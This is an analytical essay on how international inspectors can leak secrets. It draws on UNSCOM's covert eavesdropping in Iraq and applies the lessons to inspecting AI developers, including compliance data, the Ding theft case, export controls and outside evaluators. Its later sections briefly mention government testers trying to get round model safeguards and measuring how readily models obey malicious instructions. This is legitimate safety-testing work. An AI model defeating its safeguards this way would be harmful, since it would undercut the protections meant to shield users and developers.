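On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, Gellman and Lynch both reported that Washington had used UNSCOM's operation to penetrate the units that protected Saddam Hussein. Gellman cited unnamed confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, who said that Annan had convincing evidence. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the UN had "only rumours", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Gellman's sources may have had a motive beyond concern for the UN, since some of Annan's advisers acknowledged that he was trying to press Butler to resign.

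Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone or helped others to spy. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials at first called any intelligence they had received a by-product of the search for weapons. Within two days they had confirmed the radio monitoring, including the takeover in 1998. They also conceded that Washington had kept material that might help it destabilise Saddam Hussein, but said the material had proved of little value.

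Their denials did not rule out much of what the newspapers had alleged. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said that as far as he knew the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". That could be true of an operation set up to find weapons, even if the CIA later used the recordings against the regime. Butler could speak only for what he knew and had approved.

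A second report by Gellman (1999), published on 2 March, described an operation that UNSCOM's chairmen had not approved. UNSCOM had video cameras at many of the more than 300 sites it monitored, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside the equipment. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have trouble intercepting such signals because they travel in a narrow beam between towers.

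Most of this traffic concerned routine Iraqi army business. It was useful to American military planners, but an UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in troop rotations. The CIA reportedly informed Duelfer so that headquarters staff would not get in the way, but it did not inform Ekéus or Butler. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. One official said the United States hadn't wanted its access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it operated. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and accepted it because they thought discovery was unlikely.

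The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than for the scanners. Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and unpublished classified documents. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. But the American government had firmly denied placing agents on inspection teams without UNSCOM's consent, and it declined to repeat that denial when Gellman asked. Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the story. It is probably true, since Gellman described the equipment and the people in detail and the government had a strong reason to deny it if it could.

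Other claims have less support. Ritter said that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he did not offer proof for all his claims. According to some reports, the intercepts helped the United States choose its bombing targets in December 1998, though Lynch left this question open. The bombs did hit organisations that UNSCOM had been studying, including the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, but American planners had other sources on such prominent buildings.

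### Iraq expels the Americans

Iraq had accused UNSCOM's Americans of spying well before any of this became public. On 29 October 1997, its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Security Council that Iraq would cooperate only if no American took part in UNSCOM's activities inside the country. Iraq gave the ten American inspectors there a week to leave, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported, and also wanted the U-2 flights to stop.

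IAEA safeguards agreements let a host veto inspectors, but Iraq had no such veto. According to a United Nations (1997) account of his press conference, Butler pointed out that Iraq's agreement with the council obliged it to accept whatever staff UNSCOM hired. He suspended operations and asked whether Britons would be next. The council condemned Iraq's demand the same evening. For a week in early November, Iraq stopped teams with American members from entering sites.

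On 12 November the council adopted *Security Council resolution 1137 (1997) on the situation between Iraq and Kuwait*, which condemned Iraq for refusing inspectors "on the grounds of their nationality" and banned the responsible officials from foreign travel. Iraq expelled the Americans the next day. Butler withdrew most of the other staff so that Iraq could not choose who inspected it. Iraq's objection to a handful of people, six by IPS's count, thus halted nearly all inspections in the country.

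Russia then persuaded Iraq to let everyone return, and inspections resumed on 22 November. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UNSCOM* (1997) reports that the United States and Britain had been ready to use force but would have had little international support. Both governments insisted that Iraq had won no concessions. The Jamestown Foundation reported that UNSCOM's commissioners, meeting on 21 and 22 November, deflected a Russian proposal to employ more non-American experts. They did recommend that governments supply experts "so as to broaden the multinational nature of inspection teams", in the report that Butler (1997) sent with his *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*. But in January 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with another team because it had too many Americans and Britons, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

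Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about how many of UNSCOM's personnel were American. Aziz claimed 32 per cent, IPS reported. Butler said 14 per cent of 180 staff from 35 countries. Chile had a larger share, 22 per cent, because Chileans ran the helicopters. Both men may have been counting honestly. Butler's total covered permanent staff, including bookkeepers in New York, but UNSCOM used about 1,000 people a year, many on short assignments, and he admitted that he didn't know how many of those were American. An agreement that limits inspectors of any nationality would have to specify whether the limit applies to people on the payroll, visits or days on site.

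UNSCOM's staff were also more closely connected to American intelligence than their passports indicated. By Butler's figures, Americans, Britons, New Zealanders and Australians made up 39 per cent of the staff, and their four governments share signals intelligence. Butler mocked the Iraqis because their list of "Americans" included people from Britain, Canada and Denmark. Including them may have been a clerical mistake, but Britain was analysing UNSCOM's intercepts at the time, so a British inspector might have worried Iraq as much as an American one.

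### Was espionage the reason or the pretext?

Several facts suggest that Iraq was using accusations of espionage as a pretext. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Iraq for Attempt to Dictate Terms of Cooperation* (1997), Aziz's letter mainly complained that the council had not lifted economic sanctions, and blamed the United States and the Americans in UNSCOM for this. Six days earlier, the council had threatened new measures against Iraq in a vote that exposed divisions among its members, which Iraq had an interest in widening. While Iraq was blocking the inspectors, it moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and someone tampered with the cameras. After the Americans came back, Iraq closed its presidential sites to UNSCOM inspectors of every nationality.

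Iraq's suspicions were nevertheless largely correct. When Aziz wrote his letter, inspectors had been recording Iraq's security services for over a year, and some of the recordings had gone to the United States. If Gellman was right, the antennas in the camera relays had also been collecting army communications. Iraq probably knew or guessed part of this. American and UN officials believed the Iraqis might have suspected the monitoring because they used code words on the radio. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed coded transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Butler rejected the idea that the U-2 was spying for Washington under UNSCOM's cover. He may have been right about the plane, but he could not vouch for equipment he had not heard of.

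Iraq thus had a real grievance and used it when doing so might split the Security Council and help hide equipment. Complaints about AI inspectors are likely to be similarly mixed. A host that obstructs an inspection may have both a real fear of spies and something to hide, and proof of one does not rule out the other.

Expelling the Americans would not have ended the eavesdropping. Inspectors of other nationalities could carry scanners, and British and Israeli analysts could listen to the recordings. The relay stations would have kept working until they needed repair.

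### How UNMOVIC tried to fix the problem

UNSCOM withdrew from Iraq in December 1998, just before the bombing, and never returned. Iraq had already banned inspections when the press reports appeared, but the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue for its return. In December 1999, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

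The resolution made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or take instructions from any government. It also required recruitment from "the broadest possible geographical base", according to a United Nations plan for the new body. Iraq had complained about inspectors' citizenship, and the council responded by changing who employed and paid them, without barring Americans. The change was partly meant to keep governments from planting intelligence agents in the teams, according to the Arms Control Association.

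| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | On loan from governments, which paid them | On long-term UN contracts |
| Visiting inspectors | On loan from governments for each mission | On short-term UN contracts, drawn from a roster |
| Size | About 180 staff in November 1997, including support staff | 58 professional staff in June 2002 |
| Reserve | About 1,000 people used each year, many briefly | 230 experts available at short notice in June 2002 |
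| Training | Commissioners asked for a uniform programme in November 1997 | A month-long course, which 80 people had completed by June 2002 |

The UNMOVIC figures come from StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, so they are less reliable than UN records. They also count only professional staff, and they date from when UNMOVIC was waiting to enter Iraq, whereas UNSCOM's date from when it was working there. The smaller numbers therefore don't prove that UN contracts drove experts away. The roster had passed 300 by some point after March 2003, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, so UNMOVIC could evidently find people willing to serve on those terms.

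UNMOVIC still depended on governments to find inspectors. In November 2000 it wrote to member states again to ask for suitable candidates for its next training course (UNMOVIC, 2000). A government could have nominated an agent, who would have joined on a UN contract with a UN salary. The contract would have removed the government's open authority over the agent's work, but it would not have ended a secret agreement between them.

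UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, also wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectorate. The staff who assessed it worked in a different division from those who ran the inspections. UNMOVIC needed this intelligence as much as UNSCOM had, because a government with satellites and informants could identify a suspicious building that inspectors would otherwise miss. A one-way rule lets the inspectorate accept such a tip without giving anything in return. It can't remove the bias in what governments choose to supply, and an inspector who visits the building still indirectly confirms that someone thought it worth visiting.

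The loss in expertise is hard to measure. UNSCOM's small staff both ran the inspections and assessed the results, so they knew the sites first-hand but had little time to analyse what they collected. UNMOVIC planned to preserve that knowledge by rotating people between inspection and analysis, but its review found that the rotation had "major shortcomings in practice". Those problems came from how it organised the work and would have arisen with seconded staff too. Nearly four years without UN inspections probably did more damage. UNMOVIC's review found that Iraq resumed banned missile work during that gap, between 1999 and 2002.

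The reform does not seem to have persuaded Iraq, which rejected Resolution 1284 and admitted UNMOVIC only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. UNMOVIC's review concluded that an inspectorate must be independent and be seen as independent, but we can't tell from the Iraqi case how much independence would matter to a host that was free to refuse inspections. The case does suggest that reform after a scandal comes too late to restore a host's trust quickly. Some critics thought the council had overcorrected. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the resolution limited UNMOVIC's independence by giving the council a much larger part in managing it.

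### Which leaks can a nationality rule stop?

An inspector, or someone who works alongside inspectors, may secretly work for an intelligence service. A ban on Americans at UNSCOM would have kept out the technicians who reportedly built the relay stations, but only if it had covered technicians and contractors as well as inspectors. An AI inspectorate might install power meters or devices that record how a chip cluster is used, and whoever builds or repairs them could add a means of spying. But a ban on one nationality gives that country's intelligence service a reason to recruit someone with another passport. Even an inspector's own government may doubt his loyalty. Washington worried about a Justice Department investigation into allegations that Ritter, an American and a former Marine, had improperly given classified information to Israel.

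Even if every visiting inspector is honest, an outside intelligence service can also recruit someone at the inspectorate's headquarters or break into its computers. The host may do this too. UN officials suspected that Iraq learned of UNSCOM's movements from Iraqi officials assigned to the United Nations. A veto over visiting inspectors does not prevent such leaks, and a nationality rule for headquarters staff would prevent some recruitment but not hacking.

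Information also reaches governments lawfully. Ekéus approved the delivery of UNSCOM's recordings to three countries. Even an inspectorate that shares no raw data has to report its findings to the states that rely on them. If an agreement capped the number of AI chips and China excluded every American from the teams that inspected its data centres, the inspectorate would still have to tell Washington how many chips it had found, and perhaps where. A nationality rule can't prevent this, so a host that fears it must negotiate what the reports may contain.

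The three kinds of leak are hard to tell apart afterwards, which matters for Iran's accusations against the IAEA. Since 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing information to Israel, which the agency denies. Iranian media have cited documents that they say Iran's intelligence services obtained from Israel. Even a genuine IAEA document in Israeli files would not show how it got there. An inspector could have handed it over, someone could have stolen it from the agency's offices in Vienna, or a member state that had received it legitimately could have passed it on. Iran could use its veto, as it did in 2010 and 2023, to remove inspectors it suspected, but that would help only if an inspector was the source.

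## What could a rival's inspector learn inside an AI developer?

An inspector at an AI developer could come across seven kinds of secret: model weights, training methods, computing capacity and its bottlenecks, unreleased capabilities and test results, security weaknesses, work for the government, and the names of key staff. She could memorize some of these, but others are useful only if she copies files. A rival government could work out a few from the inspectorate's reports even if every inspector kept quiet.

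### Two terabytes or a paragraph

The weights are the most valuable file in the building, but a visitor would find them hard to take. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that the developer stores each one in two bytes:

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or about two terabytes

Nobody can memorise that much data. An inspector would need a drive and a connection to the right machine, and copying the data over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about four and a half hours. The host can search her bag, block the ports on its computers and watch for large transfers.

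A useful training insight may fit in a paragraph. For example, a researcher might mention over lunch that her group spent four months on a new way of ordering the training data, and that it helped small models but not large ones. A rival who heard this could skip those four months of work. A hundred words take up about 600 bytes, less than a three-billionth of the size of the weights, and a bag search can't find what an inspector remembers. The inspector would have to recognise that the remark was useful. A technician who counts chips might not, but an agreement that bans some kinds of research would need inspectors who could.

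Minor details can also help a rival steal more important secrets. An inspector might notice that a team shares one password or that a server runs outdated software. She could pass that on in a sentence, and hackers abroad could use it to try to steal the model's weights. The tip becomes useless once the developer fixes the fault, but the developer may not know that anyone has noticed it.

| Secret | Can she carry it in memory? | Could compliance data reveal it? | How long it keeps its value |
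|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, she must copy them | No | Until the rival has a model as good |
| Training methods | The main idea, yes; code and exact settings need copying | Partly, through the length and size of runs | Until someone publishes, rediscovers or improves on them |
| Computing capacity and bottlenecks | The main figures, yes | Yes, and the agreement may require it | Months for a chip count, years for the weak points of a site |
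| Unreleased capabilities and test results | The headline results, yes | Partly, through the timing of large runs | Usually until release |
| Security weaknesses | Often | Sometimes, through access logs | Until the developer fixes them |
| Government work | That it exists, yes; its content usually needs copying | Partly, through reserved chips or closed rooms | Often years |
| Names of key staff | Yes | Rarely | Years, while they stay in the field |

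Nobody has measured how fast these secrets lose their value, so the estimates in the last column are rough. The effect of a leak also depends on the gap between the two countries. If the host leads by six months, an insight that saves its rival two months removes a third of the lead. A leak has no effect if the developer would have published the insight before the rival could use it.

### Assurance exposes the host

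In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections that would seem to benefit them because access that shows whether a state is complying also reveals other information that affects the balance of power. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack it.

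In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches. The watching state needs a high enough chance of detecting a violation that cheating isn't worth trying. The faster the other state could arm, and the more it would gain by doing so, the higher that chance has to be. This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because at some point the watching state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement. Where satellites and spies can't do the job alone, an agreement is possible only if

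minimum openness that deters cheating ≤ maximum openness that is safe for the host

The maximum depends on what each side could get by breaking the agreement. Suppose keeping it is worth 10 units in total, divided between the two states. The host could get 4 units by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, so it must receive at least 4 to stay in the agreement, which leaves at most 6 for the watching state. If the access needed to deter cheating would let the watching state get 7 by exploiting what it has learned, no division of the 10 units satisfies both. Less revealing inspections might reduce that 7 to 5, leaving one unit to spare.

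Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections give the watching state no advantage, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host loses nothing by opening up as far as necessary. The obstacle in their model is that the watching state can't commit to ignoring what it learns.

In the model, an inspector's nationality can affect how much access the host can safely allow. If she doesn't report to the watching state, that state gains less from the same access, so the host can allow more. This works only if she keeps the collateral information to herself and the watching state still believes her findings.

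Their account of Iraq fits much of UNSCOM's history. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the obstruction helped persuade the United States that they continued. The argument is slightly too simple, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended and moved monitored equipment while keeping inspectors out in 1997. It still explains how a largely compliant state could look guilty.

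A host may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a broad arms limit would have required because it feared they would expose gaps in its forces. An AI developer might be just as unwilling to reveal that half its chips sit idle for lack of electricity, or that its newest model has disappointed its own staff. A rival that learned this might press its advantage instead of accepting limits.

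The model is about military power and treats the watching state as a single calculating actor. Real governments sometimes take risks the model would not predict. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can lead a rival that expects deception to gamble on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Why mixed civilian and military use is the hard case

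Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between assurance and security to be worst where a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it has agreed to limit. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this conflict varies between technologies, depending on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes more information unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

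A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access, but a tour of the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or its car industry. Ships are used widely by navies and shipping firms, but a battleship doesn't look like a freighter, so states could verify limits on warships from a distance. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and are also widely used, so the close access inspectors need could expose other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements on technologies of this kind.

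Their evidence covers 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms but not components such as microprocessors, so it doesn't directly test whether states could agree to limit AI chips. The prospects for such an agreement look poor by their two criteria, since the same chips can serve a hospital, a chatbot or an intelligence agency, and inspectors can't tell which by looking at the rack.

Suppose the owner of the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier, which could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, rents a fifth of it to the defence ministry. The host would want to keep inspectors away from those 2,000 chips, but at the same speed they could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. If the agreement capped training runs at 5 × 10^24 operations, a run on those chips alone could exceed the cap. The relying state would have to trust the host's account of how the chips were used, or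 the host would have to let a rival see some of its military computing.

Moving the military work to a separate building would help with the shared racks, but inspectors would then want to know what was in that building. Civilian sites are sensitive too. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a visit to a drone factory shows how many military drones the country could build in a war, and where to sabotage production. They also expect states to worry about industrial espionage. At an AI developer, that would be hard to separate from military espionage.

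AI computing is easier to monitor than drones or cyber weapons because a large training cluster is an industrial installation that needs a great deal of power, cooling and networking equipment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a weapon.

### What compliance data gives away

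Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare any training run above a set size before it starts. To check these declarations, a monitor might ask how many chips a country has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and for what. The monitor could also learn from the answers how quickly that country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

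A rival can learn a lot even from summary figures if they arrive regularly. Suppose a developer reports only the share of its chips in use each month, and the figures run 40, 40, 95, 95, 95 and 30 per cent. A rival could guess that a large three-month training run has just ended and that a new model may be on the way. Daley adds that analysts could combine such reports with electricity use, satellite pictures, job advertisements, publications and shipments. A host must also consider what a rival with better AI systems will be able to extract from the same records in five years.

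A nationality rule can't prevent such inferences, because the relying state is entitled to the reports.

Daley mainly argues that trying to solve one of these problems can make another worse. A host that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the host more afraid of spying. Better analysis software may also make agreement harder, because software that can spot a hidden training run in a small amount of data can probably find other secrets in it too.

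Daley draws on the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so inspections gave real assurance, but also chances to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Daley doesn't claim that the number of inspections was the only obstacle to banning them.

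The loop is plausible, but no measurements from AI support it. It also need not continue forever, because governments can decide to tolerate the remaining doubt, which is how Daley thinks they settle such questions anyway. He also proposes technical ways to separate compliance data from the rest. But he assumes that both sides want early warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to declare its training runs.

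### What has already leaked: the Ding case

Employees, like inspectors, could leak a developer's secrets, and the best-documented theft from an American AI developer was by an employee. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023.

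The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems for linking thousands of chips into a supercomputer, its custom network cards and the software that assigns work to the machines. Prosecutors listed no model weights among the stolen secrets. 2,000 pages of plain text take up only about six megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large model. But the stolen pages covered how a leading developer builds and runs its computing capacity, and an inspector of data centres would be physically close to that equipment.

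The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) explains how Ding allegedly got the material out. Google had guards, cameras and software that logged transfers from its network, and it limited network access for staff travelling in China. Ding copied text from internal files into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In November 2023 he pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. While he was in China in early December, a colleague scanned his badge to make it appear that he was in the office. Google noticed some new uploads that month, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of December, 19 months after they began, when it learned of his pitch and searched his network history.

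On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Linwei Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the judge's view, Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

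The case is therefore weak evidence of Chinese state espionage, but strong evidence that someone with ordinary access can take AI secrets out of a well-guarded company. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went unnoticed for 19 months, and a trained intelligence officer might do better. Ding apparently wanted to found a company, and an inspector from any country might have the same motive.

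How much the theft helped China is unclear. Ding's company told its staff that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, but nothing in the court documents shows that it built a working copy. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned the company and four others. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Ding's company, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the next day that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

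### Copying a model without entering the building

Distillation is a way of copying some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The more a company sells access to its model, the more chances others have to do this.

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. The commerce ministry's October statement was about stolen documents and doesn't address that accusation. Distillation is hard for outsiders to establish. Two models may give similar answers because one trained on the other's, or because both trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. The company that runs the original model has the best evidence, in its records of who asked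 what, but it also has a commercial interest in the accusation.

Once a model is on sale, a rival can question it and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping inspectors away from the model therefore does little to stop a rival from learning how it behaves. Outsiders cannot yet question an unreleased model, so an inspectorate that tests one would need to limit the number of questions and keep the answers on the host's premises. Otherwise, a rival could use the answers as training data.

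### How much would an inspector add?

An inspector could probably tell a rival little about most training methods that it couldn't learn more easily from other sources. Researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Ding had years of access, a company laptop and colleagues who trusted him, while an inspector sent to count chips on a three-day visit would have an escort and probably no account on the network.

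An inspector who spent months in a research group, with the right to read code and question staff, would be in a position more like Ding's. She would also be harder to deter than Ding, who went to prison. Treaties usually give inspectors some immunity from the host's courts, so the host's main remedy would be to send her home.

A rival might learn most from an inspection where it now has to guess. Its intelligence service may estimate from satellite pictures that a data centre holds between 60,000 and 120,000 chips. If an inspector reports 70,000, the rival can plan with much more confidence. An inspection could also replace guesses about an unreleased model's test results or about which hall is used for military work. The agreement may require the inspector to report the chip count, so a host that is unwilling to reveal it should not sign. The test results and the location of military work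 are collateral information, and a host has good reason to care who learns them.

A nationality rule would protect a host most under a ban on research, because inspections to verify the ban would reveal methods and people, the secrets an inspector can most easily remember. It would help least under a simple cap on computing, since the relying state is supposed to learn most of what the inspectors see.

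### When showing something counts as exporting it

American law may restrict what a foreign inspector can see even if the host government and the developer both want to admit her. Under US export rules, letting a foreign national see controlled technology or source code inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation or a look at a technical drawing may be enough. If an ordinary export of the same technology to China would need a licence, showing it to a Chinese inspector in Texas generally needs one too.

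The deemed export rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Shanghai who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, whoever employs her and wherever her parents live. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign. Ding became one in 2021, before the thefts began, so Google would not have needed a deemed export licence to show him its chip designs. Most host vetoes rely on the same quick test, so they also miss ties to another country through an employer or family.

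US export controls apply to AI only where the particular technology is on the government's control list. Counting chips in a data hall should rarely reveal listed technology, but seeing detailed chip designs or manufacturing methods might. The status of model weights has been unsettled. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced that it would withdraw the rule. An AI agreement would do better to state what inspectors may see than to depend on whichever version of the list is in force.

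US export rules contain a licence exception for the IAEA's safeguards work and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It mainly covers the equipment, software and related technology that the inspectorates need for their own work, so it isn't a general permission to show inspectors a company's secrets. The exception names those two regimes, so a new AI inspectorate would need its own.

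Without an exemption from export controls, the developer would have to apply for a licence before showing an inspector anything on the control list. The US government could then accept a Chinese inspector under the treaty but keep her from seeing the relevant records by leaving the application pending, much as a host can keep out an accepted IAEA inspector by not issuing a visa. China has its own export control and state secrets laws, and could use them to do the same to an American inspector in Shanghai.

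## Who may look inside a foreign AI developer today?

Governments and private evaluators already examine foreign AI developers, mostly remotely. British officials test American models at the developers' invitation. The European Union can demand access and fine a company that refuses. No government is known to send inspectors into a rival's AI companies, but the existing arrangements show how much developers will let outsiders see and how rarely anyone asks about those outsiders' citizenship.

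### British testers and American models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested American models before their release since 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published the results of their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developers kept the models' weights, and the testers gave the models tasks in biology, hacking and programming and tried to get round Claude's safeguards.

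OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had since given the British institute's testers versions of its models with some protections switched off, along with unpublished details of how its safeguards worked. A tester with that access learns how to defeat an American product's defences, and that knowledge could help a hostile government. OpenAI accepted the risk because the testers reported the weaknesses they found and its engineers could fix them.

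The institute's staff need British security clearance, which depends on a person's background and time in the country as well as on citizenship. The published test reports mention no further nationality condition set by the companies. An American developer therefore relies on the British government to vet the testers, and this is easier because the two countries already share intelligence. Testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse a test, limit it, or provide the model so late that the testers have only a few days.

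The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Britain and the United States share methods and results, but American officials have little to inspect in return because most leading developers are American. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company.

CAISI has also evaluated a rival's models without anyone's permission. In September 2025 it published tests of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could run on its own computers because DeepSeek had released the weights for anyone to download. CAISI could measure what the models did and how easily they obeyed malicious instructions. But the weights didn't show how many chips DeepSeek owned or what it was training next, so tests of this kind can't check whether a developer is complying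 with a cap on training.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for US government review of the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The order also aims to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). A government with that aim may well welcome British testers but not Chinese ones.

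### What the European Union can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) wherever its developer is based. It can do so if the developer's written answers leave its compliance with the Act unclear, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention visits to the developer's offices.

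The Commission can fine a developer that refuses an evaluation up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026, and it can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. The US government has no formal veto over an evaluation, but it could threaten trade measures or apply export controls to the technology the Commission asked to see.

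The EU's leverage comes from its market. A developer could escape the AI Act by not offering its model in Europe, and the Act largely exempts models that a company is developing and hasn't yet placed on the market. An agreement between rival states would probably need to cover unreleased models, since a state could gain an advantage from a powerful model that it never sold.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. They must have the right expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work objectively. There is no citizenship requirement, so the Commission could legally appoint an American, or even a Chinese national, to examine an American model. It can choose experts from the Act's scientific panel, which does have nationality rules. Most of the panel's seats, of which there are up to 60, go to nationals of EU states and closely associated European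 countries, and the rest are open to others.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel summarises research and does not carry out inspections. Both the EU and the UN use nationality to share out seats among countries. A host state uses it to keep out people it distrusts, so a cap of two Americans wouldn't reassure a government that objected to even one.

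American companies have objected to the EU's rules, but not to the evaluators' nationality. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. American officials also pressed the EU over the code that year. Google signed, but warned against requirements that would expose trade secrets. This complaint comes closest to the concerns of a host state, but it would apply equally to American evaluators.

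### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic has since let in six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. That is far more access than an inspector who came only to count chips would get, and close to what the employee who stole Google's files had.

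METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models, meaning the design of the neural network. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks. An inspector could memorize the main points of an architecture, which may be why Anthropic withholds it even from evaluators who work in its offices. Anthropic doesn't withhold everything an inspector could remember, though, since the evaluators can presumably learn a good deal about the safeguards and their failures.

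In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero lists four requirements for an evaluator, and nationality is not among them. An evaluator needs expertise in testing advanced models, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. It also needs independence, so it shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it for money or operations.

These rules guard against evaluators who are too close to the company, but a host state would also worry about evaluators' ties to another government. An engineer on loan from a foreign ministry could easily pass the independence test by owning no Anthropic shares and taking no money from the company. If the United States and China borrowed Anthropic's criteria for an inspectorate, they would have to add a rule about ties to governments.

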